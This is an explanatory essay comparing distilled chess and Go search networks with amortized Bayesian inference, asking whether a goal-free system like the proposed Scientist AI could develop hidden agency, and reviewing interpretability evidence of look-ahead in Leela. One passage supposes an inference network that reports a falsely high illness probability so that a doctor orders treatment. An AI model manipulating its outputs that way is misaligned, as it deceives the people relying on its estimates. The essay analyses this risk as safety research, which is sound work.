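# Distilled game search and amortized Bayesian inference compared as sources of hidden agency

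## What are distilled search and amortized inference, and why compare them?

Distilled search and amortized inference are methods of training a neural network to immediately give an answer that would otherwise take a long computation. In distilled search, the network learns to pick good moves in a game without exploring possible lines of play. In amortized inference, it learns to output probabilities without calculating them by Bayes' rule.

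The comparison matters to AI safety because of two papers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined a chess network trained on the output of a search program. It found that the network represents later moves in the best line of play, and that in some positions its choice of the current move depends on them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own, with amortized inference central to its design. If copying search can teach a network to look ahead, copying Bayesian calculations might teach it something similar, and a system meant to have no goals might then contain some of the mechanisms for pursuing them.

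### How a game program turns search into a network

For most of the history of computer chess, programs had two parts: a search function that tried out moves and replies, and an evaluation function that scored the resulting positions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The classical search method, minimax, assumes that each side will pick its own best move. It looks as far ahead as time allows and tries every move, since a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006, samples lines of play and deliberately skips some moves. In Go, it worked much better than minimax. Ten years later AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined MCTS with neural networks, beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one.

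*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) then presented AlphaZero, which is given only the rules and starts from random play. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a single number estimating the final result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Researchers usually call these the policy network and the value network, although in AlphaZero they are two outputs of one network.

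The search uses both outputs to simulate lines of play from the current position. At each step, the program favors moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that the policy output rates as likely, and that have so far led to positions with high values. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the averages for the moves that led there. After a set number of simulations, the program counts how often it visited each move available in the current position. Moves with many visits kept looking good as the search went deeper.

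Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy output gives three candidate moves 50, 30 and 20 percent, and that the program runs 100 simulations. The simulations repeatedly find a strong reply to the first move, so the search shifts to the second, and the final visit counts are 15, 75 and 10. Training then shifts the network's output for this position from 50/30/20 toward 15/75/10. When a similar position comes up, the network gives more weight to the second move before any search has begun, and the search can use its simulations to explore deeper lines of play. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) describes this cycle, in which the network's "distilled" policy guides the next search, which improves the policy again.

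The positions come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides of each game and chooses moves by search, so no human games are needed. The rules determine who won, and training also moves the value output toward that result. The network lets the search examine far fewer positions. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a champion program of the classical kind, while examining 80 thousand positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

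Running a game engine's network without search is one way to estimate how much of the search the network has learned. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament of chess engines with and without search. AlphaZero's policy network alone reached an Elo rating of 1777, compared with 2470 when it could run 400 simulations per move. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a lead of that size is expected to take about 98 percent of the points. For Leela Chess Zero, a later engine built on AlphaZero's design, the ratings were 2292 without search and 2858 with it. The networks therefore hold much of what search finds, but both engines are still much stronger when they can search.

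The same researchers also tried distillation without self-play. They took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish 16 score the legal moves in each, and trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The largest reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without running a search program. Memorization cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But in the engine tournament the network scored 2299, about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data, and Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation is still out of reach. These ratings don't show what the network computes in place of the search. It might rely on a huge number of rules of thumb, or it might do some searching of its own.

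### How an inference network replaces a Bayesian calculation

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into a posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

Take a medical test, again with invented numbers. One person in a hundred has the illness (the prior). The test comes out positive for 90 percent of those who have it and for 5 percent of those who do not (the likelihoods). Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive; 9,900 are healthy and 495 of them test positive as well. Of the 585 people with a positive result, 90 are ill, so the posterior is 90/585, or about 15.4 percent. As a formula:

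P(ill | positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.154

If a second, independent test is also positive, 15.4 percent serves as the new prior and the posterior rises to about 77 percent.

The bottom half of the fraction is hard to compute because it adds up every way the data could have come about. Here there are two ways, illness and a false alarm. With 30 possible conditions that can occur in any combination, there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and each further condition doubles the number. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains, but to say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, one has to consider every other kind of weather and whether somebody turned on the sprinklers. For most practical questions, computing the exact sum is infeasible.

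Statisticians have long used sampling methods instead, especially Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves step by step from one hypothesis to another and spends more of its time on the probable ones. MCMC can be slow, and it has to start again for each new question. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. In the simplest version, a program simulates patients by drawing each patient's conditions from the prior and then drawing test results from the likelihoods. The network receives only the test results and outputs probabilities for the conditions, and training corrects it using the simulated patient's actual conditions. Over millions of patients, the best output for a given set of results is the share of patients with those results who had each condition, and that share is the posterior. With the single test above, the best output for a positive result is 15.4 percent.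 The same procedure works for 30 conditions without computing the billion-term sum.

This training produces an approximation. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can fall short. The network may miss a whole region of good explanations, or it may find the region but get the details slightly wrong.

### Scientist AI

All this matters most for Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025 as an alternative to AI agents that plan and act by themselves. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the observed data and weights each one by its posterior probability. The prior favors short theories, halving with every extra bit of length. An inference machine, which is an inference network in the sense just described, then takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. It can learn largely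 from synthetic examples that the world model generates. The system could help scientists choose experiments, or serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it above some threshold. None of this exists yet at scale. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have so far tried these inference methods only on theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), a later overview from LawZero, the organization building the system, divides it somewhat differently, into a "generator" of hypotheses and an "estimator" of probabilities, and describes the work as under way.

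### The analogy

The two kinds of training line up closely.

| | Distilled search | Amortized inference |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the problem | The rules of the game | A prior and a likelihood |
| Slow computation | Tree search over lines of play | Summing or sampling over hypotheses |
| Fast replacement | Policy and value network | Inference network |
| Training examples | Games of self-play | Cases simulated from the model |
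| Optional extra work at run time | More simulations | Generating explanations before answering |

Scientist AI's proponents have drawn this parallel themselves. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu compare the rules of Go to a compact world model and champion-level play to inference, which takes a very large network even though the rules are few. They describe classical inference methods, including MCMC, as brute-force search, and write that a trained inference machine can "amortize search". Bengio and colleagues used Go again in 2025 to argue that their approach could be powerful. They say AlphaGo became superhuman because it could train on games generated from the rules, whereas a program that imitates experts can only play as well as the best humans. Since they use the analogy to argue for capability, they have little ground to object when others apply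 it to safety.

Researchers on the game-playing side use the same vocabulary. Ruoss and colleagues put "amortized planning" in their title. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) sorts the methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, into iterative inference (mostly planning) and amortized inference (mostly learned policies). Marino, Piché and colleagues, in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, call certain policy networks "a form of amortized optimization". Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* separates direct optimizers, which choose actions by assessing their consequences, from amortized ones, which learn a mapping from inputs to solutions. AlphaZero would combine the two, with MCTS as the direct part and the network as the amortized part.

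It is less certain how far the mathematics agrees. Bengio and Hu define inference broadly, as finding the most probable solutions given a query and some knowledge, so choosing a Go move counts as inference almost automatically. In the medical example, 15.4 percent is the probability of something, whereas AlphaZero's visit counts form a probability distribution that nobody derived from a prior and a likelihood. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) calls AlphaGo's policy networks amortized and adds that it was "not yet clear" whether MCTS performs variational inference, a standard family of methods for approximating posteriors. It is safer to claim only that in both cases a fast network substitutes for a slow procedure that works through many candidates.

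### The worry and the proposed disanalogy

The worry conflates look-ahead, search and agency. Look-ahead means using representations of future states or moves to decide the present output, and a single line of play is enough for it. Search means generating and evaluating several candidates, whether moves, plans or hypotheses, before settling on an output. Agency here means selecting outputs for the effects they will have, and it is hidden when it arises in a trained network without anyone having specified it.

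In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues use, White gives up a knight on g6 so that a rook can deliver checkmate on h4 after Black captures. A network that plays the knight move because it represents the later rook move is looking ahead. If it also compares that line with a quieter one, it is searching. An example of hidden agency would be an inference network that reports a 40 percent chance of illness, when the posterior is 15.4 percent, because the higher number will lead a doctor to order treatment.

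The chess network was trained only to reproduce what a search had found, and it learned to look ahead as part of doing so. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along one line of play, but not whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it does consider more than one. An inference network also has to compress a computation over many candidates, and one worry is that it too might learn to generate and check some of them internally. A further worry is that this process might come to serve some end other than accuracy, and the chess results offer little evidence either way on that. Bengio and colleagues do not expect agency to emerge in Scientist AI, but they say the question needs further research.

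Their main reply is that the two tasks differ in kind, because a game has a result to win and an opponent to beat, and a posterior has neither. Bengio and colleagues call a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They argue that a classifier that learns only to assign high probability to what was observed has no such preference. Fornasiere and colleagues repeat the contrast and add a requirement, which they call consequence invariance, that no training signal may depend on what the network's predictions bring about in the world. In the medical example, 15.4 percent is the right answer whether or not the doctor acts on it, so training doesn't reward the network for anticipating what the doctor will do.

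This difference is real but easy to overstate. The chess network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead learned by supervised training on records of searches that an earlier model had run, not by playing to win, so it was also a predictor trained on fixed examples. Winning influenced its training only because the search that produced those examples favored winning moves. The remaining difference is that distilled search predicts moves that a search selected for where they lead, while amortized inference predicts probabilities that follow from a prior and some data. Even this difference blurs when the probabilities concern someone else's plans. An inference network that predicts a grandmaster's next move isn't trained to win, but it would still predict better by working out where the moves lead.

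## How do the training targets differ?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from a target. Distilled search and amortized inference use almost the same loss but train networks to predict different targets. The target in distilled search mostly records which move is best, while the target in amortized inference is a posterior, which adds up the support for every hypothesis.

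### The search target

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, write out the rule by which AlphaZero's simulations pick each move. For every move a in a position s, the program computes

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

and follows the move with the highest score. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, and P(s, a) is the probability the policy output gives it. N(s, a) counts how often simulations have taken the move, N(s) is the total over all moves, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

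In the earlier example, the policy output gave three moves 50, 30 and 20 percent, and 100 simulations visited them 15, 75 and 10 times. Suppose their average values are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.16, and c is 1. Their scores are then almost equal, at 0.343, 0.339 and 0.342. The next simulation takes the first move because it has the highest score, even though its average value is the lowest. The second move collected 75 visits because its high average kept its score close to the others as its exploration bonus shrank. The visit counts therefore reflect the values indirectly.

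The same rule also applies to the opponent's moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero flips the sign of the value at each turn, so that the search looks for good moves for whichever side is to play.

When the simulations run out, the program divides each count by the total. This gives the target π, here 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10. Silver and colleagues used 800 simulations per move during training, and trained the network to reduce

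loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here p(a) is the network's probability for move a, v is the game result it predicts, and z is the actual result. The last term is a small penalty on large weights θ.

The middle term is a cross-entropy. With natural logarithms, it is 1.17 when the network outputs 50/30/20 and the target is 15/75/10. Its minimum for this target is 0.73, reached when the output matches the target. This minimum is the target's entropy, which measures how spread out the target is. The remaining 0.44 of the 1.17 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. So the policy loss is a constant plus the KL divergence from the target to the network's output.

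Suppose someone draws one of the 100 simulations at random, and the network has to give probabilities for that simulation's first move. The cross-entropy above is the average of −log p(a) over many such draws. In that sense, the policy network is trained to predict search statistics, and its loss contains no term for winning.

The value output is also a forecast. The number that minimizes squared error is the average, so if the program's games from similar positions end in 50 percent wins, 30 percent draws and 20 percent losses, the best output is 0.3, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1. Leela outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. These outputs forecast the results of the program's games against itself, so a position that perfect players would draw may still deserve a value of 0.3 if the program often makes mistakes when playing the opponent's side.

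### The posterior target

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of the other objective, amortized Bayesian inference. The training program draws a task from a prior, generates a small dataset from that task and hides one label. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes the rest of the dataset as input and outputs a probability distribution for the hidden label. The program repeats this with a new dataset each time.

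In the medical example, x stands for the test results and y for the patient's condition. The joint distribution p(x, y) is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, and the program samples from it by simulating patients. If q(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to condition y, the loss is the average of −log q(y | x) over simulated patients:

L = E[−log q(y | x)], with (x, y) drawn from p(x, y)

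To see what minimizes this, group the patients by their test results:

L = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y | x) [−log q(y | x)]

The inner sum is a cross-entropy between the true posterior p(y | x) and the network's output. Adding and subtracting log p(y | x) inside the brackets splits it into two parts:

L = Σₓ p(x) { H[p(· | x)] + KL[p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x)] }

The entropy H depends only on the prior and the likelihood, so training cannot change it. The rest of the loss is the average KL divergence from the posterior to the network's output, which reaches its minimum of zero when the output equals the posterior. Müller and colleagues prove this for their setting, provided the network can represent the posterior.

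The posterior probability of illness after a positive test was 15.4 percent. A network that reports this figure has an average loss of 0.429 on patients who test positive. If it reports 40 percent to get a doctor to order treatment, as in the earlier example of hidden agency, its loss rises to 0.573. The difference of 0.144 is the KL divergence, which training tends to reduce whatever the reason for the distortion.

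The policy loss in AlphaZero has the same form, with the visit distribution π in place of the posterior. Some other methods of distilling search also use this form. In *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019) convert the values found by search into a distribution over actions and train a network toward it with a cross-entropy loss, which they call an "amortization loss".

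A game program has to run its search on every training position to get its targets, whereas the program that simulates patients produces its targets without computing a posterior. An inference network can therefore learn to approximate posteriors that nobody could have computed for it.

This approach is easiest to check where an exact answer exists, as it does for the Gaussian process, a standard model for fitting smooth curves with error bars. Müller and colleagues found that their network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and that the fit improved as they trained on more datasets. When they also made the settings of the Gaussian process uncertain, no exact solution was available, but the network still had a lower loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar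 check on a different statistical problem, using a prior simple enough to make the Bayes-optimal estimator computable. The trained transformer came very close to that estimator.

### One tree, two readings

Since the losses match, any difference in what the networks have to compute must come from the targets. For example, in a small tree, options A and B might each lead to two leaves, with the numbers 0.9 and 0.2 under A and 0.5 and 0.4 under B.

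In the first reading, the numbers are the player's chances of winning a game. The player picks A or B, and the opponent then picks the leaf. A sensible opponent answers A with the leaf that gives the player a 0.2 chance and B with the leaf that gives a 0.4 chance, so B is the better move.

The same tree can also represent a question about evidence. A and B are now two diseases, each with two strains, and all four strains are equally probable before any tests. Each leaf gives the probability of the observed test results if the patient has that strain. Because the priors are equal, they cancel, and the posterior for A is (0.9 + 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.55. The posterior for B is 0.45, so this time A ranks higher.

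Next, raise the 0.2 to 0.41 and leave everything else alone.

| Leaves under A | Leaves under B | Value as a game | Best move | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4 | A 0.20, B 0.40 | B | A 0.55, B 0.45 |
| 0.9, 0.41 | 0.5, 0.4 | A 0.41, B 0.40 | A | A 0.59, B 0.41 |

The best move flips, while the posterior for A only rises from 0.55 to about 0.59. The flip happens in the last 0.01 of the change, since the player should still choose B at 0.39. Raising the 0.9 to 1.0 does not change the best move, because the opponent would never let play reach that leaf, but it still raises the posterior for A from 0.55 to 0.57.

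To name the best move, a network has to identify the opponent's critical reply and judge it accurately. A good general impression of the other lines doesn't help if that judgment is wrong. In chess, for example, a single quiet defensive move can refute a combination. To get the posterior roughly right, the network needs only a rough idea of all four leaves, because a modest error in any of them produces a modest error in the answer. So a network seems to gain more from following particular lines in the game than in the inference problem. This comparison depends on the leaf numbers being results in one case and likelihoods in the other, a distinction that is less sharp when researchers deliberately rewrite rewards as likelihoods, as some do.

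### Softer maximums

The toy tree overstates the contrast because AlphaZero's training target comes from a search that averages evaluations instead of taking a pure maximum. If the simulations followed both of the opponent's replies equally often, the search would value A at 0.55 and B at 0.45, and would choose A. A's value falls toward 0.2 only as more simulations follow the opponent's stronger reply. Silver and colleagues see an advantage in averaging because the network's evaluation errors tend to cancel across a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the root.

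Frankston and Howard use a one-player tree to show what happens without enough concentration. Going left ends the game with a value of 1. Going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. A plain average values the right branch at −0.5, so left looks better, even though a player who goes right can then choose 2. Their algorithm first improves the policy at the lower position and then passes the result up, which raises the right branch's value to about 1.98 and gives it 98.4 percent of the final probability.

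Even after the values have settled, weaker moves keep some visits. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* shows that the visit counts approximate the solution of a maximization problem, in which the search maximizes expected value minus a penalty for departing from the policy network's probabilities. The solution is

π(a) = λ · P(a) / (u − Q(a))

where u is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength of the penalty, λ, is roughly c/√N, so it fades as the number of simulations N grows. (Game researchers call P the "prior", but the paper notes that the term has nothing to do with Bayesian statistics here.)

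We can apply this to the toy tree, with c at 1 and equal starting probabilities, assuming the search has already found the correct values of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. With 800 simulations, B receives about 92 percent of the target and A about 8 percent. If A's value rises to 0.41, A receives about 57 percent. The target shifts far more than the posterior did, but it doesn't flip completely. With 80,000 simulations, A's share would be about 85 percent, and the target approaches a hard maximum as the search gets longer.

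In real positions with one clearly winning move, the target is close to that limit. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on 23,601 chess puzzles that its network solves and 8,648 that it gets wrong. The search stopped after a median of 809 visits on the solved puzzles and 861 on the others. On average, it put 95.3 percent of the target on the solution for the solved puzzles and 93.1 percent for the others. Quiet positions with several decent moves should give flatter targets, which require less exact calculation from the network.

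### Posteriors that need search

The toy tree also makes inference look too easy, because it has only four hypotheses and all of them explain the data tolerably well. Suppose a program multiplies two random prime numbers and shows the network only the product. Simulating a case takes one multiplication, but inferring the primes is harder. Given the product 8,633, the posterior puts all its weight on the pair 89 and 97, so a rough impression of the other pairs is useless. Finding the right pair by hand would require trying divisors. For primes of several hundred digits, nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer, and much of modern cryptography relies on this.

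Gregory Cooper proved the general result behind the example in 1990. Exact inference in Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables and their probabilistic dependencies, not neural networks) is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve many scheduling, routing and logic problems for which no fast method is known. Inference is this hard because a Bayesian network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, 30 fair coins can stand for 30 statements that may be true or false, with a final variable that is "on" only when the coins satisfy every condition of the puzzle. The probability that it is on equals the number of solutions divided by 2³⁰, so computing it exactly reveals whether the puzzle has a solution and how many it has. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that approximating these probabilities to within a fixed error is also NP-hard.

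These are worst-case results. Exact inference is fast when the diagram is a simple tree, and many practical problems lie between these extremes. *Transformers can do Bayesian Clustering* (2025) deals with one of the harder problems, sorting data points into groups. The exact posterior is generally impractical to compute because it requires summing over all the unknown group assignments and parameters. Training a network in advance doesn't remove the difficulty, because a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of work in one pass. On the hardest questions it will probably give poor answers unless it has learned a shortcut or can try out candidate answers.

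The loss also determines how much the hard questions matter, because the derivation above weights the KL divergence for each input by p(x), the frequency of that input in the simulated data. If the logic puzzle has a single solution, the final variable is on in only one simulated case out of a billion, and ignoring that case barely raises the loss. In the prime number example, every training case is hard, so the whole loss depends on finding the factors. Scientist AI may face many problems of this second kind. Only a few of the many possible short theories are likely to fit a body of scientific data, and a network that cannot find them will give wrong probabilities. Averaging therefore removes one reason to follow individual candidates, but the network still has to find the theories that fit.

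### Moving and fixed targets

A game network also changes its own target as it learns. Silver and colleagues updated a single network continually and used the latest version to generate the next games, 44 million of them in chess. Once the policy output has moved toward 15/75/10, the next search of a similar position may find a flaw in the second move and return, say, 10/50/40. The correct output has then changed even though the rules and the position have not. This can continue until search no longer improves on the network, so a network that has learned to match one level of search soon has to match a stronger one.

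In *Eric Jang*, an interview with an engineer who rebuilt AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel writes that the search "suggests a strictly better action every single move". That is a fair description of a search with ample compute, but the training target can also repeat the network's mistakes. In 49 of the 8,648 puzzles that Leela's network got wrong, the training search missed the solution too. Sandmann and colleagues found that in most of these cases the value output rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search rarely visited it.

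With a small search budget, a search can happen to spend most of its visits on bad moves. The resulting target favors those moves, so the next search visits them more. Hamrick and colleagues tested this in a chain of 11 states with 100 actions at each, where most actions could end the attempt. An AlphaZero-style agent that learned from visit counts performed poorly with few simulations, while one that learned from the search's value estimates was much more reliable. With larger budgets, both solved the task. Stored search results also become less useful and possibly misleading as the network improves, although the researchers did not find this to be a problem in practice.

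By contrast, once the prior and the likelihood are fixed, the posterior does not change during training. The right answer for a positive test is 15.4 percent on the first day and on the last, and the question does not get harder as the network becomes more accurate. Some distilled networks also have fixed targets, such as the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. It learned from stored searches, although a long cycle of improvement had produced them.

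Scientist AI's targets might move too, because the world model that generates training cases implies different probabilities as it learns. In the medical example, better data might show that one person in fifty has the illness instead of one in a hundred, which would raise the right answer from 15.4 to about 27 percent. Unless the system's own outputs influence the data used in later training, that change comes from learning more about patients, not from the inference machine getting better at its task.

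## What look-ahead has been found in chess networks trained on search?

When the best move depends on a particular line of play, a network that is good at finding that move may contain some information about the later moves in the line. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all looked for this information in the same network, a version of Leela with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. Their main experiments didn't use Leela's search program, so every move came from a single pass through the network.

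The network's layout makes it unusually easy to study. Leela is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares, whereas a language model has one for each word or piece of a word. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, its activations, which the layers update in turn. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. A head computes a weight for every pair of squares that sets how much the activations of one affect the update of the other. After the last layer, the network scores each move using only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might store later moves in a similar way, on the squares where the pieces would land.

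### Puzzles that call for look-ahead

In all three studies, a "move" is one player's turn, which chess players call a half-move. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the sacrifice is the first move, Black's capture is the second and the rook's checkmate on h4 is the third. So the third move is the starting player's second turn, and the seventh is their fourth.

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They kept a puzzle only if Leela assigned each of the player's moves in that line a probability of at least 50 percent and a tiny network with 390,000 parameters assigned none of them more than 10 percent. The tiny network also had to assign the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that there was one line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, met these criteria.

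These filters are designed to favor look-ahead by removing most positions that a simple rule of thumb can solve. They also favor sacrifices. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47 percent before filtering. The effects described below are generally weaker in the other 17 percent. Erik Jenner later wrote, in a comment on his post about the paper, that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, though this was an impression and not a measurement.

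### Swapping activations between two boards

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information stored at a particular location inside it. The researchers run the network once on the puzzle and once on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer works. They then copy the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run, and let the remaining layers compute the output. If the winning move's probability drops sharply, the original activations for that square in that layer held information the network used to find the move.

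The alteration has to be subtle, or it will change activations across much of the network. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or shifting a piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10 percent while barely affecting the tiny network. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, on the file where the rook gives mate.

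They measured the damage in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which 50 percent is 0. In layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most harmful of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered them by 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50 percent to about 37 percent. The comparison leaves out two squares that matter for less interesting reasons: the altered square, which holds the only difference between the two boards, and the square where the first move lands, which feeds directly into the move's score.

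The important square also changes with depth. In the knight puzzle, patching h6 does the most damage in the early layers, while h4 matters in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The averages over all puzzles follow the same order. Jenner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured the predicted chance of winning instead of the probability of the move, so the value output also depends on the third move's square.

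The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, and the researchers are unsure why. The replies may be too obvious, or erasing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. In the toy tree earlier, the result depended entirely on the opponent's best reply. These puzzles are a poor test of that dependence, because the filters kept only puzzles whose reply even the tiny network could predict.

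### How the later move affects the earlier one

The information on h4 has to reach g6 to influence the choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the largest weight carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

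They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. That is a striking effect for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights the network computes for each position, though drops this large occurred in only a minority of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. But when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, those other weights matter more than this one, so the head may be doing something else in those puzzles.

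A second group of heads seems to work out what a later move would accomplish. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could compute what a rook there would attack. To test this, the researchers took puzzles whose best line continues past the third move. They blocked the information leaving the third move's square only in the heads for the piece that moves there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

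Patching and blocking show that a square matters, but they don't show what it encodes. For that, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts something from them. Given the square g where the first move lands, the probe scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third move:

P(third move lands on y) ∝ exp[(U h_y) · (V h_g)]

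h_y and h_g are the activations of the two squares, and U and V are learned matrices. The form copies the way L12H12 computes its own weights. After training on 70 percent of the puzzles, the probe identified the right square in 92 percent of the rest, using activations from layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right in only 15 percent, so the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself. The 92 percent figure depends on the filters, which kept only puzzles that Leela solves and that have a predictable reply. A probe can also detect information that a network never uses, so the patching results are needed as well.

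### Longer lines and second candidates

Cruz applied the same methods to longer lines and estimated that the network looks up to seven moves ahead. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the fifth move's square has a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles, but the effect for the seventh is small. A probe for the seventh move does only slightly better than one trained on a random network. These results suggest that the network uses the third move and often the fifth, and that the seventh is at or near its limit.

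Cruz also grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and the results varied greatly between groups. The third move's square matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. It matters least when the third move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to, as in a recapture. The same ordering holds for the fifth move and, less clearly, for the seventh. In some groups, L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's, suggesting that the network reuses one mechanism at several depths.

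But the mechanism isn't general. L12H12 is more important in lines that end in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, is more important in lines that do not. In two groups of three-move puzzles, patching any single head had no strong effect. Leela appears to have specialized routines for different kinds of position, unlike a search program, which handles a sacrifice and a recapture with the same routine. Some of Leela's routines appear to work at more than one depth.

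Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz tested whether the network compares alternative lines, using 609 positions found among about 4 million puzzles. In each position, the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent each, and both moves led to a predictable reply and third move. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. The network therefore seems to represent later moves from both lines at once, and both affect its choice.

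This is the best evidence so far that the network searches and doesn't only look ahead, but it has a simpler explanation. The probabilities of all the moves add up to 1, so anything that weakens one first move automatically strengthens its rivals. The network could follow each line separately and compare them only at the last step, where it turns scores into probabilities. Cruz observes that L12H12 handles the two lines independently, which fits this explanation. That would still be a search of two candidates, but a tree search would also consider several replies to each move and pass the results back up the tree. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group Cruz reports. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

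### Solutions that the final layers discard

A network might look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues investigated this in an August 2025 paper, since revised, using the logit lens, a technique that shows which moves the network favors after each layer. To find what it would play after layer 9, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the policy output. This method requires no extra training, unlike a probe, and gives a probability for every legal move after each layer.

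They had the readouts play a tournament against one another, which gave these Elo ratings:

| Readout after | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength barely changes in the middle layers, then rises steeply from layer 12, which contains L12H12. This would be expected if look-ahead contributed to ordinary play, but much else changes in the late layers too. The readouts also do not approach the final answer smoothly. In one checkmate puzzle that the network solves, they favor queen moves at first, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move at layer 12, and they rank the winning knight sacrifice highest only at the end.

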